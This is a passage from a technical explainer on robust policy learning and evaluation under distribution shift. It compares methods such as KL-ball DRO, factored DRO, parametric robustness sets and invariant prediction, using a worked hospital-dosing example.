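2. In each environment, fit an equation that predicts each shifted variable from its parents.
3. Record the smallest and largest value of each number in the fitted equations.
4. Find the values within these ranges that give the lowest mean reward, leaving the unshifted mechanisms as they are.
5. Find the policy with the highest mean reward under those values.

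The equation for a shifted variable W has the form

$$W=\beta_W+\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{parents of }W}\beta_{Wz}\,z+(\varepsilon_W+\mu_W)\,\sigma_W$$

Here $\beta_W$ is the intercept, each $\beta_{Wz}$ is the effect of one parent, and $\mu_W$ and $\sigma_W$ shift and scale the noise $\varepsilon_W$. Changing the intercept has the same effect as changing the mean of the noise, so the analyst lets only one of them vary.

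For hospitals 0 and 1, the tests should flag only M. With enough data, the fitted intercepts are 0 and 1, while the effect of severity X and the spread of the noise are the same in both. The optimisation therefore varies only the intercept, between 0 and 1, and the analyst does not have to choose a radius. When Y is a harm, the worst intercept is 1 and the worst mean dose is also 1.

The ranges do not record which values occurred together. Hospital 2, introduced earlier, has an accurate instrument and patients who are two units sicker, so its mean dose is 2. If the analyst includes it, the tests flag both X and M. The method then combines hospital 2's patients with hospital 1's instrument, for a worst mean dose of 3, which none of the three hospitals has. That is sensible if illness and instrument faults vary independently, but too cautious if the hospitals with the sickest patients always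 maintain their instruments well. (A ball that contains hospital 2 needs a radius of 2 and allows a mean dose of 3.46.)

An analyst with further knowledge can add it as a constraint. Avery and colleagues give the example of a security manager who expects 25 per cent more breaches than average in a new computer system and can require the worst case to match that expectation.

### Finding the worst case and then the policy

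Step 4 is a mathematical program (an optimisation subject to constraints), which commercial software can solve. A variable's effect and its value may both be unknowns in the program, and their product is not linear. Avery and colleagues replace each such product with a new variable. If an effect β lies between l and u and multiplies a value v, the new variable has to lie between lv and uv, which are both linear in v. The replacement works only if v is never negative, so they rescale all the data to lie between 0 and 1.

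For yes-or-no variables, the equation gives the log-odds, and a curve converts these into a probability. The software cannot handle the curve directly, so Avery and colleagues approximate it with three straight lines. At log-odds of −2, for example, the approximation gives a probability of 0.20 instead of the true 0.12.

Most robust methods have to search for the worst case again whenever the policy changes. Avery and colleagues find it once, before they look for a policy, and prove that this is enough under certain assumptions. The proof again relies on the requirement that no variable be negative. If readings could be negative, a weaker effect of the reading on the reward would hurt patients with positive readings and help those with negative ones, so the worst effect would depend on whom the policy treated. When no reading is negative, the smallest effect is the worst for everyone. The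 proof also assumes that the worst versions of all the mechanisms can occur together, and that the training data contain every action for every kind of person.

A second proof shows that learning a policy requires less modelling than evaluating one. If the patients in a new hospital are older, the average reward may change a great deal, but the best treatment for a 70-year-old stays the same. The best policy depends only on the mechanisms through which the action affects the reward, so shifts in the variables that come before the action affect a policy's worst-case value but not which policy is best.

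### The synthetic and voting experiments

Avery and colleagues compared their method with a KL ball and with factored DRO, which uses separate balls for the covariates and the reward. They measured bias as a method's estimate of the worst-case reward minus the actual worst case, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. An overly cautious method has a negative bias.

The synthetic data had ten variables in a known causal graph, with linear mechanisms and three possible actions. Most coefficients varied between −3 and 3 across datasets. The researchers used five datasets in full and only the covariates of five more. To find the actual worst case, they generated 1,000 datasets and took the lowest reward.

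Their method had the least bias regardless of the amount of uncertainty, the sample size or the number of uncertain variables. It still performed well when they made the covariates' mechanisms nonlinear and kept the reward linear. When they also made the reward a sine of its parents, which no straight line fits well, it did worse but still tended to outperform the other two methods.

The bias figures depend on two approximations that have opposite effects. The fitted ranges are usually too narrow. If a coefficient is equally likely to take any value between −3 and 3, the smallest of five draws is −2 on average, so the method can miss the worst values. But the benchmark is too mild when many coefficients vary, because 1,000 random datasets are unlikely to include one where all the coefficients are near their worst values at once.

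On the synthetic data, the main advantage of the researchers' method for learning policies was reliability. Factored DRO did not converge, because the covariates differed so much between datasets that their ball was very large. The ordinary KL ball did converge, but its policies varied more from run to run. When the researchers added a little noise to the data, neither KL method converged, while the results of their own method hardly changed.

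The real data came from a randomised experiment on how to get people to vote in Michigan's 2006 primary election. Researchers sent people one of four letters or no letter:

- a letter that encouraged them to vote
- a letter that told them that researchers were monitoring whether they voted
- a letter with their own voting record
- a letter with their own and their neighbours' voting records

Avery and colleagues trained on five cities and tested on five others, each with more than 2,000 people. They learned the causal graph from the data and used background knowledge to rule out impossible arrows, such as an effect of voting on a person's year of birth.

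The tests flagged six variables: the outcome Y, household size, year of birth, and whether the person had voted in the 2000, 2002 and 2004 primaries. They did not flag sex or turnout in the 2000 and 2002 general elections. The flag for Y is weak evidence that voters differed between cities, because the researchers built a difference between cities into the outcome. Y is 1 if the person voted and 0 otherwise, minus the simulated cost of any letter. Part of that cost depended on the city and rose from 0.01 in City 1 to 0.05 in City 14, so Y's mechanism would have differed even if people in every city had responded to the letters in the same way. However, these costs differ by at most 0.04 between training cities, so the test may also have detected a real difference in turnout.

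The method again had the least bias in evaluation, this time measured against the lowest reward in any of the other cities. That benchmark comes from only a handful of real cities, so a future city may give a lower reward.

Limiting the optimisation to the shifted variables did not produce better policies than the KL methods on the voting data, and produced slightly worse ones at some sample sizes. Avery and colleagues conclude that the causal model was not needed to find a good policy, and attribute the slightly worse results to errors in the model. Their proof helps explain why the list of shifted variables helped so little with learning. The letters act directly on the outcome, and the other five flagged variables come before it. Shifts in age, household size and past voting change how many people vote on average but not which letter works best for a given person, so only the flag for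 Y could affect the policy.

### When the analyst chooses what can shift

*Factored DRO* (Mu, Chandak and colleagues, 2022) needs less causal knowledge. It splits the joint distribution into two parts, the distribution of the covariates and the distribution of the reward given the covariates and action. The analyst sets a radius for each part to limit how far it can shift. Separate radii prevent the worst case from putting the whole shift into whichever part does more harm, which an ordinary ball with a single radius allows.

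For the two hospitals, the covariates are X and M and the outcome is Y. All of hospital 1's divergence is in the covariates, so the right radii are 0.5 for the covariates and 0 for the outcome. The worst mean dose is then √2, or about 1.41. This is better than 1.73 because the doctors can no longer change their behaviour, but still above 1 because the covariates' ball allows patients to be 0.71 units sicker while the instrument reads 0.71 units too high.

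Mu and colleagues' strongest argument for the split is that, with yes-or-no rewards, an ordinary ball often makes no difference to the choice of policy. Suppose one policy succeeds with 50 per cent of people in the training data and another with 40 per cent. With a radius of 0.1, their worst-case success rates are about 28 and 19 per cent. The worst-case rate depends only on the training rate and rises with it, so the ranking never changes. With a separate ball for the covariates, the ranking can change, because a policy that fails badly for one group does worse when that group grows.

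Mu and colleagues trained policies on one city in their voting experiment and tested them on cities with very different covariates. Factored DRO learned better policies than DRO with the ordinary ball, which performed like a non-robust method. Mu and colleagues used the yes-or-no outcome and subtracted the same cost, 0.09, for every letter. Avery and colleagues' costs varied by letter and city, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

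A shift in the covariates matters for learning only if the policy is too simple to choose the best action for every kind of person. Mu and colleagues assume that policies usually are this simple. A linear policy, for example, has to compromise between groups, and the best compromise depends on the groups' sizes. Avery and colleagues' proof that such shifts are irrelevant applies to policies that can choose an action separately for each kind of person.

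Parametric robustness sets allow finer control. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) ask the analyst to name the mechanisms that might change, use a few parameters δ to describe how each could change, and limit the size of δ. In their main example, a model diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, so it may fail in a hospital with a different testing policy. The analyst can limit how far the log-odds of testing rise or fall, separately for sick and healthy patients. Without a limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

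The method needs data from only one environment. For small shifts, Thams and colleagues approximate the expected loss by a quadratic function of δ, whose coefficients the analyst can estimate from the training data. In the two-hospital example, let δ be the amount by which the instrument reads too high, and let Y be the loss. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[Y]\approx\mathbb{E}[Y]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,M\mid X)\big]+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y,(M-\mathbb{E}[M\mid X])^2\mid X\big)\big]$$

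The first covariance is 1 and the second is 0, so the mean dose rises by δ. If the analyst limits δ to 1, she gets a worst-case mean dose of 1 without having seen data from hospital 1.

Thams and colleagues tested the approximation on a model that guesses a person's gender from computer-generated photographs of faces. They used 31 parameters to vary the frequencies of attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The model's accuracy was 91.2 per cent on the original distribution. The approximation found shifts that lowered this to 87.4 per cent on average, while a search that reweighted the training data lowered it only to 88.9 per cent and took about 200 times as long. The method evaluates a given model and does not train a better one. They also warn that it can give false confidence if the analyst leaves out a change that later happens.

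| Method | Who decides what can shift | Who decides how far | Worst mean dose in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | Nobody, since everything can | The analyst, with one radius | 1.73 |
| Factored DRO | The analyst, for covariates and outcome as two blocks | The analyst, with two radii | 1.41 |
| Parametric robustness sets | The analyst, for each mechanism | The analyst, with limits on δ | 1 |
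| Structural equations with CI tests | The tests, given a causal graph | The fitted equations | 1 |

(Each row assumes that whoever decides gets it right. The true mean dose in hospital 1 is 1.)

Avery and colleagues also tried the quadratic approximation of Thams and colleagues, using the CI tests to choose which mechanisms could change. They could run it only for the policy that had collected the data. The approximation had somewhat more bias than their own method on the synthetic data and about the same on the voting data. This suggests that on real data, deciding which mechanisms can change may matter more than how one searches for the worst case.

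Other researchers still use a distance between distributions to define the set, but shape the set with causal knowledge. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) combines the DRO and causal approaches by describing sets of limited interventions on a causal model. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) measure distance in a way that is consistent with the structural equations, so that the set contains more realistic distributions.

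### Relying on what did not change

An analyst can also use the same tests to find relationships that stayed the same and rely only on those, instead of guarding against the mechanisms that changed. If a set of inputs passes the tests of invariant causal prediction, described earlier, a model that predicts the outcome from those inputs should also work in new environments where that relationship stays the same.

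*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) considers environments in which the inputs' distribution may change in any way and by any amount, but the outcome's mechanism stays the same. The linear model with the smallest worst-case squared error over all these environments predicts the outcome from its parents, with their causal effects as coefficients. An analyst who wants protection against unlimited shifts in the inputs can therefore use this model without specifying an uncertainty set.

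For the dose Y, this loses no accuracy. The reading M is Y's only parent, and predicting the dose from the reading gives a mean squared error of 1 in both hospitals. Predicting it from severity X, with an intercept halfway between the two hospitals' values, gives an error of 2.25 in both, so avoiding the shifted mechanism is clearly better here than hedging against it.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that the sets of inputs that pass are exactly those that contain all of the outcome's parents and none of its direct or indirect effects. The theorem assumes that the environments differ enough to make every other set fail. The parents are always the smallest such set, but an analyst who stops at the first set that passes may include unnecessary inputs, such as X when predicting the dose.

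Patel also found that the tests were the weak point. Two natural designs with a nominal false positive rate of 5 per cent wrongly rejected stable relationships 49.3 and 100 per cent of the time. A third was better but still rejected them too often.

Testing every set also becomes impractical with many inputs, since 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* gives a faster method for linear models. For each input, an optimiser looks for the most stable set that excludes it. If even this set is not stable, the input must be a parent. The method measures stability by whether the regression coefficients and the average prediction error are the same in every environment.

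### Policies that ignore unstable covariates

In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to policies. An invariant policy chooses actions using only covariates whose relationship with the reward is the same in every environment. They show that invariance matters only when some relevant variables are hidden. If the analyst has recorded everything that affects the reward apart from random noise, and the reward's mechanism does not change, the best action for a given person is the same in every environment.

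Suppose nobody recorded severity, and a treatment helps patients who are sicker than average and harms the rest. Doctors should treat patients with readings above 0 in hospital 0, but only those with readings above 1 in hospital 1, where the instrument reads one unit too high. The reading's relationship with the benefit differs between hospitals, so an invariant policy ignores the reading. It might use age instead, if age has a stable relationship with the benefit.

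The test for such a policy must account for how treatments were chosen in the data. If doctors relied partly on the reading, a faulty instrument changes who gets treated at each age. The relationship between age and outcome can then look unstable even if it would be stable under a policy that used only age. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore test each set of covariates as if the data had come from a policy that used only that set. They prove that the best invariant policy has the best worst-case performance, even in unseen environments, under several assumptions, including that the reward mechanism doesn't change.

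However, ignoring the reading can make a policy much less beneficial. Suppose the benefit of treatment equals a patient's severity, which averages 0, and the reading is the only covariate. Treating everyone with a reading above 0 gives an average benefit of 0.28 per patient in hospital 0 and 0.22 in hospital 1. A policy that ignores the reading can only treat everyone, no one or a random selection of patients, and the average benefit is 0 in each case. Using the reading would be worse than ignoring it only if a fault could give sicker patients lower readings.

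### Avoiding a shifted mechanism or hedging against it

How large a shift might be often decides which approach is better. Suppose a doctor wants to estimate a patient's severity X from the laboratory reading M, and the instrument in a new hospital may read up to h units too high or too low. Severity has no parents and M is one of its effects, so no stable set of inputs contains M. A doctor who uses only stable relationships has to estimate 0 for everyone, with a mean squared error of 1. A doctor who hedges can multiply the reading by a slope a. Her error when the instrument is off by b is

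$$(1-a)^2+a^2+a^2b^2$$

The worst case is b = h or b = −h, and the slope that minimises it is 1/(2 + h²).

| Largest possible fault h | Best slope | Worst error with the best slope | Worst error with hospital 0's slope of 1/2 | Error if she ignores the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 25.5 | 1 |

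As the possible fault grows, the best slope approaches zero, so hedging turns into avoidance. This is a simple case of Bühlmann's result. If the doctor knows h, hedging does at least as well as avoidance in the worst case, because she can choose a slope of zero. Thams and colleagues make the same point about the model that diagnoses a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a test. A model that ignores everything about testing is safe under any testing policy, but too cautious if testing policies differ only a little.

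Avoidance is better when nobody knows how large the shift could be. If the doctor assumes that h is 1, she uses a slope of 1/3, and her error exceeds 1 once the real fault is larger than 2. Ranges fitted to a few past environments carry this risk because the next hospital may fall outside them.

Avoiding the shifted variables is not an option if the tests flag the outcome itself, because even its parents then predict it differently across environments. This happened in Avery and colleagues' voting data, where the cost of a letter varied by city. An analyst there can only hedge, or measure what differs between the cities and add it as a covariate.

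The average outcome can also change even when a relationship is stable. The relationship between M and Y is stable, but the mean dose still rises by 1 when the instrument is faulty. An analyst can rely on that relationship to predict the dose for a patient with a known reading, but to know how much harm a new hospital's patients might suffer on average, she still needs an uncertainty set that includes the instrument.

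## What a wrong list costs the optimisation

In the two-hospital example, the laboratory instrument in hospital 1 reads one unit too high, which raises the mean dose from 0 to 1. A robust optimisation that treats only the reading M as uncertain finds this worst case. With a wrong list of shifted variables, the size of the error depends on how the analyst limits the movement of each listed mechanism. She might give each one its own KL budget of 0.5, the divergence the real fault causes, or have them share one budget of 0.5. She might also fit each mechanism in both hospitals and use the fitted values as its range, as Avery and colleagues do.

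| Variables on the list | A budget of 0.5 for each | One shared budget of 0.5 | Fitted ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the test missed M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y instead of M | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M and Y | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| X, M and Y | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

(The figures are worst-case mean doses with unlimited data. The true value is 1.)

If the list omits M, the optimisation has no shift to account for. If a standard treatment had an average harm of 0.5 in every hospital, the analyst would still keep the current doses, which do twice as much harm as that treatment in hospital 1.

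False positives raise the worst case when every listed variable gets its own budget. Each budget allows one more unit of dose, so three budgets give a worst case of 3, the same as a plain KL ball with a radius of 1.5. A plain ball with a radius of 0.5 is enough to contain hospital 1, and its worst case is 1.73. An analyst who tests first can therefore end up more cautious than one who never tested. A shared budget avoids this, because listing every variable then gives the plain ball.

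With fitted ranges and unlimited data, a false positive does no harm. The doctors respond to readings in the same way in both hospitals, so the two fitted equations for Y agree and the range for Y has no width. For the same reason, listing Y instead of M gives 0. The KL budget gives 1 for that list, but only by coincidence.

### Fitting a range for every variable

With 200 patients per hospital, the fitted intercepts of an unshifted mechanism differ by chance, with a standard error of about 0.1. The optimisation uses whichever intercept gives the higher dose, which raises the worst case by 0.04 on average for each unshifted variable on the list.

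At this sample size, a test is likely to miss only small shifts. Its power is about 17 per cent for a shift of 0.1, 52 per cent for 0.2 and over 99 per cent for 0.5. Missing a shift of 0.1 lowers the estimated worst case by only 0.1.

Instead of testing, the analyst could fit a range for every variable and let the unshifted ones come out narrow. She would lose very little with three variables, but with many the noise adds up, because the optimisation allows the worst values of all the mechanisms to occur together.

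Suppose 50 variables form a chain, each equal to the one before plus standard normal noise, and only the intercepts can vary. The table compares two cases in which the last variable's mean really rises by 1.

| Real shifts | Range for every variable | Ranges only where p is below 0.05 | Ranges only where p is below 0.001 (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, by 1 | 2.95 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
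| Ten variables, by 0.1 each | 2.68 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

(The figures are average estimates of the worst-case mean, with 200 patients in each of two hospitals.)

Testing removes most of the noise, because an unshifted variable gets a range only if its two intercepts differ by about 0.2 or more. This works well when one mechanism has shifted a lot. When ten have each shifted a little, the tests miss most of them after the Bonferroni correction, so the optimisation guards against almost none of the shifts. The case for testing first therefore depends on shifts being few and large. More environments increase the noise, because the optimisation then picks the highest of several estimates. With five hospitals of 200 patients each, every unshifted variable adds 0.08, compared with 0.04 for two hospitals.

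The same problem occurs in classification with many features. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) calls it noise accumulation and illustrates it with 1,000 features. Two classes were easy to separate using 2 features and still separable using 40, but with 200 the accumulated noise outweighed the extra signal. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* proves that a simple classifier using all the features can do no better than random guessing unless the signal is extremely strong. It recommends selecting features with a two-sample t-test first, much as the analyst here selects mechanisms with a CI test. Both selection methods assume that most features, or most mechanisms, do not matter.

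These calculations also assume that the fitted equations have the right form. Suppose the instrument in hospital 1 reads five units too high, and doctors in both hospitals raise the dose by only half a unit for each unit of reading above 2.5. A straight line fitted in hospital 0 has an intercept near 0 and a slope of 0.98. In hospital 1, where most readings are above 2.5, the intercept is 1.1 and the slope is 0.52. If the analyst lists Y, the optimisation combines the higher intercept with the steeper slope and gives a worst-case mean dose of about 6.0. The true value in hospital 1 is 3.7, and more data would not reduce the error.

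Missed shifts can also be large. GCM misses an instrument fault that only adds noise, however large the sample. This fault leaves the mean dose at 0, so missing it does no harm if side effects are proportional to the dose. But if only doses above 3 are dangerous, and the variance of the instrument's noise rises from 1 to 4, the share of patients given a dangerous dose rises from 4 to 11 per cent.

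### Dropping shifted variables at random

Avery and colleagues tested how mistakes affect their worst-case estimates. In one experiment, they removed randomly chosen variables from the list of shifted ones. In another, they randomly rewired a percentage of the arrows in the causal graph without creating loops. They ran ten trials for each setting.

Both kinds of mistake made the estimates vary more from trial to trial. The researchers explain that some mistakes are very harmful and others hardly matter. In their synthetic data, most coefficients varied between −3 and 3, but two on the path to the reward varied between −30 and 30, so the effect of dropping a variable depended heavily on which one it was. The variation between trials fell again once nearly all the variables had been dropped, because little was left to choose at random. Assuming the wrong shape for the noise made little difference.

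The experiments cover only some of the errors a faulty test can cause, since none of them added an unshifted variable to the list. They could have done so on the voting data, where the tests had left sex and turnout in two general elections off the list. On the synthetic data, every variable was uncertain to begin with, so there was none to add. For the same reason, rewiring the arrows in the synthetic graph could distort the fitted equations but could not cause a false alarm.

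The random removals also differ from the mistakes of a real test, which mostly misses small shifts. They drop large and small shifts equally often, so they probably overstate how much a given number of misses harms the optimisation. A more realistic simulation would add unshifted variables to the data, run the CI tests at several sample sizes, and pass the resulting lists to the optimisation.

### Significance and size

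In a large enough sample, a test flags even shifts that are too small to matter. Budhathoki and colleagues argue that in a large system some mechanisms are always changing, and investigating all of them takes too many resources. They therefore measure how much each mechanism contributed to a change. For a change in the joint distribution, a mechanism's contribution is its term in the sum of KL divergences described in the first section.

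A term can be large without affecting the outcome. An instrument that reads one unit too high gives a term of 0.5, and so does one that doubles the contribution of severity, but only the first changes the mean dose, raising it by 1.

To explain a change in one target variable, such as the mean dose, Budhathoki and colleagues replace the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and record how the target changes. The result can depend on the order. Suppose average severity is 0 in the old hospital and 1 in the new one, where the instrument also doubles the contribution of severity. If the patients change first, the mean dose rises from 0 to 1, and changing the instrument raises it to 2, so each contributes 1. If the instrument changes first, the mean stays at 0 until the patients change, so the whole increase of 2 is attributed to the patients.

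The Shapley value, from game theory, is a mechanism's average contribution over all possible orders. Here it is 1.5 for the patients and 0.5 for the instrument. For n mechanisms, the general formula is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{T\cup\{j\}}[Y]-\mathbb{E}_{T}[Y]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_T[Y]$ is the mean of Y when only the mechanisms in the set T are new. The Shapley values add up to the total change and can be negative. If the doctors in hospital 1 correct for the faulty instrument, as in the earlier example, M contributes 1 and Y contributes −1. The total is zero, but a robust optimisation should still guard against both changes, because the next hospital may have only one of them.

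With real samples, even an unchanged mechanism gets a contribution that is not exactly zero. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore suggest running the CI test first. If the test detects no change in a mechanism, the analyst sets its contribution to zero and estimates the mechanism from both samples together, which makes the estimate more precise.

Their simulations used two to five variables. The last was an effect of all the others, which were independent of each other. Each mechanism had an even chance of shifting. With shifts of 1 to 5 units and samples of 500, the errors in the Shapley values, summed over all variables, averaged 0.29 when the mechanisms were estimated with linear regression, which was the right model for these data. Gradient boosted trees, a more flexible method, did worse at every sample size, and their errors grew with the size of the shifts. The simulations estimated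 every mechanism separately in each sample, so they do not show how much testing for shifts first would have helped.

Budhathoki and colleagues also applied the method to 30,718 US census records from 1994, treating men and women as the two environments. They wanted to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. Nearly all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation given education. Education itself and the mechanism for income given education and occupation contributed almost nothing. But the data recorded people's level of education and not their subject, so some of the difference attributed to occupation may come from what people studied at university.

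In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) report several problems with using Shapley values on an online marketplace's sales figures. Two of the researchers also worked on the original method. Comparing consecutive months, each with about 30 daily observations, gave results too unstable to use, so they compared whole years. When the causal graph was wrong, the method identified the wrong causes. For a system of 34 variables, estimates took minutes and confidence intervals took over ten minutes.

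They also object to averaging over all orders. If price affects units sold, they argue, the price has to change first, and an average that includes the reverse order measures the wrong thing. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes the alternative as attribution along a causal path, where each mechanism changes after those of its causes. For the hospital with sicker patients and a doubling instrument, this method attributes 1 to each. It also requires far fewer estimates. With ten mechanisms, Shapley values require estimates for 1,024 combinations of old and new mechanisms, while the causal path requires nine.

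The objection is not decisive for shifted mechanisms. Severity causes readings, but the hospital could have replaced its instrument before or after its patients became sicker. Someone who knows the order of events can use it, and otherwise averaging over orders is reasonable. For a robust optimisation, it may be more useful to calculate how far the worst case falls when one variable's range is removed, because this measures the shift's effect on the decision.

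### Choosing variables and ranges from the same data

An analyst who uses the same patients to select variables and to set their ranges will tend to overestimate the shifts she finds. If the instrument reads 0.2 too high and there are 200 patients per hospital, the test flags M mainly in samples where the estimated difference happens to be large, and the estimated shift in those samples averages 0.28. For an unshifted variable that the test wrongly flags, the estimated difference averages 0.23 in magnitude.

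Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, call this practice double dipping. In one simulation, they picked the candidate with the highest measurement and calculated an ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval for its true mean. The interval contained the true mean 89 per cent of the time when the best candidate was clearly better than the rest, 78 per cent when the differences were moderate, and less than 1 per cent when there were none. Selection therefore has little effect on the estimate of a one-unit fault, because the test would flag that fault in almost any sample.

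Learning the causal graph from the same data adds another selection step. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) explain in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* that an algorithm may draw an arrow between two unrelated variables because they happen to be correlated in the sample. The same chance correlation will then push the estimated effect along that arrow too far from zero. One safe correction divides the significance threshold by the number of possible graphs, but that number grows from 25 with three variables to more than four quintillion with ten, so the correction soon leaves almost no power.

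The simplest remedy is to split the sample, testing on one half and fitting the ranges on the other. The estimated shifts are then right on average, but the tests have less power:

| Use of 200 patients per hospital, true shift 0.2 | Chance of flagging M | Average estimated shift when flagged | Average contribution to the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients for both steps | 52% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
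| Half for each step | 29% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

(The last column counts a missed shift as zero.)

Splitting the sample avoids exaggerating the shifts the analyst finds. But it also moves the average worst case further from the true 0.2, because when she reuses the data, the exaggeration partly offsets the shifts she misses. An analyst who wants to report the size of each shift should split the sample. If she only needs a cautious worst case, splitting may make it less cautious.

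Some methods waste less data. Data carving, which Neufeld and colleagues review, reuses the first half of the data to estimate the shifts, after adjusting for its role in selecting them. It is more powerful than splitting, but the adjustment can be hard to calculate and there is little ready-made software. Data thinning adds random noise to divide each measurement into two independent parts, so every patient contributes to both steps. Gradu and colleagues instead add random noise to the choice of graph, which limits how much that choice depends on chance patterns in the sample. The analyst needs only moderately wider confidence intervals as a result. In their experiments, their method found more accurate graphs than splitting when the number of variables was large relative to the sample size.

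### Mechanisms that shift for the first time

Even a perfect list describes only the environments in the data. If new guidelines lead doctors in every hospital to prescribe half a unit more, the worst-case mean dose in the example rises to 1.5, but an optimisation that varies only M will still give 1.

Comparing more environments helps, but slowly. Suppose doctors in 10 per cent of hospitals have unusual prescribing habits, and an analyst compares five randomly chosen hospitals with a typical one. There is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five is unusual, in which case even error-free tests leave Y off the list. If she finds no shift in five hospitals, she can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 45 per cent of hospitals are unusual. She would need 29 hospitals without a shift to bring this limit down to 10 per cent. These limits do not cover a change, such as new guidelines,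 that has not yet happened anywhere.

In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) work out how well a linear prediction model can be guaranteed to perform under new shifts. They assume that the inputs may shift by added amounts, that a hidden variable may affect both the inputs and the outcome, and that the outcome's mechanism stays the same. If future shifts go in the same directions as those in the training data, the analyst can calculate the worst-case error of any model. If they go in new directions, several sets of causal effects fit the training data equally well but imply different worst-case errors. Kostin and colleagues look for the model that minimises the largest of these errors.

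The earlier example with unrecorded severity, where the dose Y equals M + X plus noise, shows the difference. An analyst predicts the dose as b times the reading, and future instruments may read up to h units too high or too low. In hospital 0 the best slope is 1.5, because a high reading also suggests a sicker patient. But when a faulty instrument adds one unit to the reading, the dose rises by only 1. If the training data include a hospital with a faulty instrument, the analyst can learn this effect. If all the instruments were accurate, she cannot, and has to assume a limit, such as an effect between −2 and 2. Her worst mean squared error is then

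$$h^2\,(2+|b|)^2+6-6b+2b^2$$

and with the effect known to be 1, the first term is only $h^2(1-b)^2$.

| Largest future fault h | Best slope, fault seen in training | Worst error | Best slope, no fault seen | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.7 | 0.33 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.8 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.9 | 0 | 42 |

If a similar fault occurred in training, the worst-case error never rises above 2, however large future faults become. Otherwise, the worst-case error grows with the square of the fault, and beyond a certain fault size the analyst can do no better than ignore the reading. Kostin and colleagues prove that both patterns hold generally in their setting. Without a limit on the causal effects, the worst-case error in a new direction can be infinite, so any guarantee against new shifts depends on an assumption that the analyst cannot check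 with the training data.

They also tested their method on gene-expression data, predicting the activity of each of 28 genes from three others. The training data included cells in which one of the three was switched off, and the test data mixed such cells with cells in which a different one of the three was switched off. When the test data contained no new shifts, methods that protect against the shifts seen in training did best. When some of the shifts were new, these methods did worse than ordinary regression. The worst-case method then did better than both, and its lead grew with the share of new shifts.

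This is encouraging, since real gene activity is unlikely to be exactly linear. But the theory does not cover a change in the outcome's mechanism, such as the new prescribing guidelines. To guard against that, the analyst has to give Y a range based on what she knows about doctors and guidelines, even though Y passed every test.
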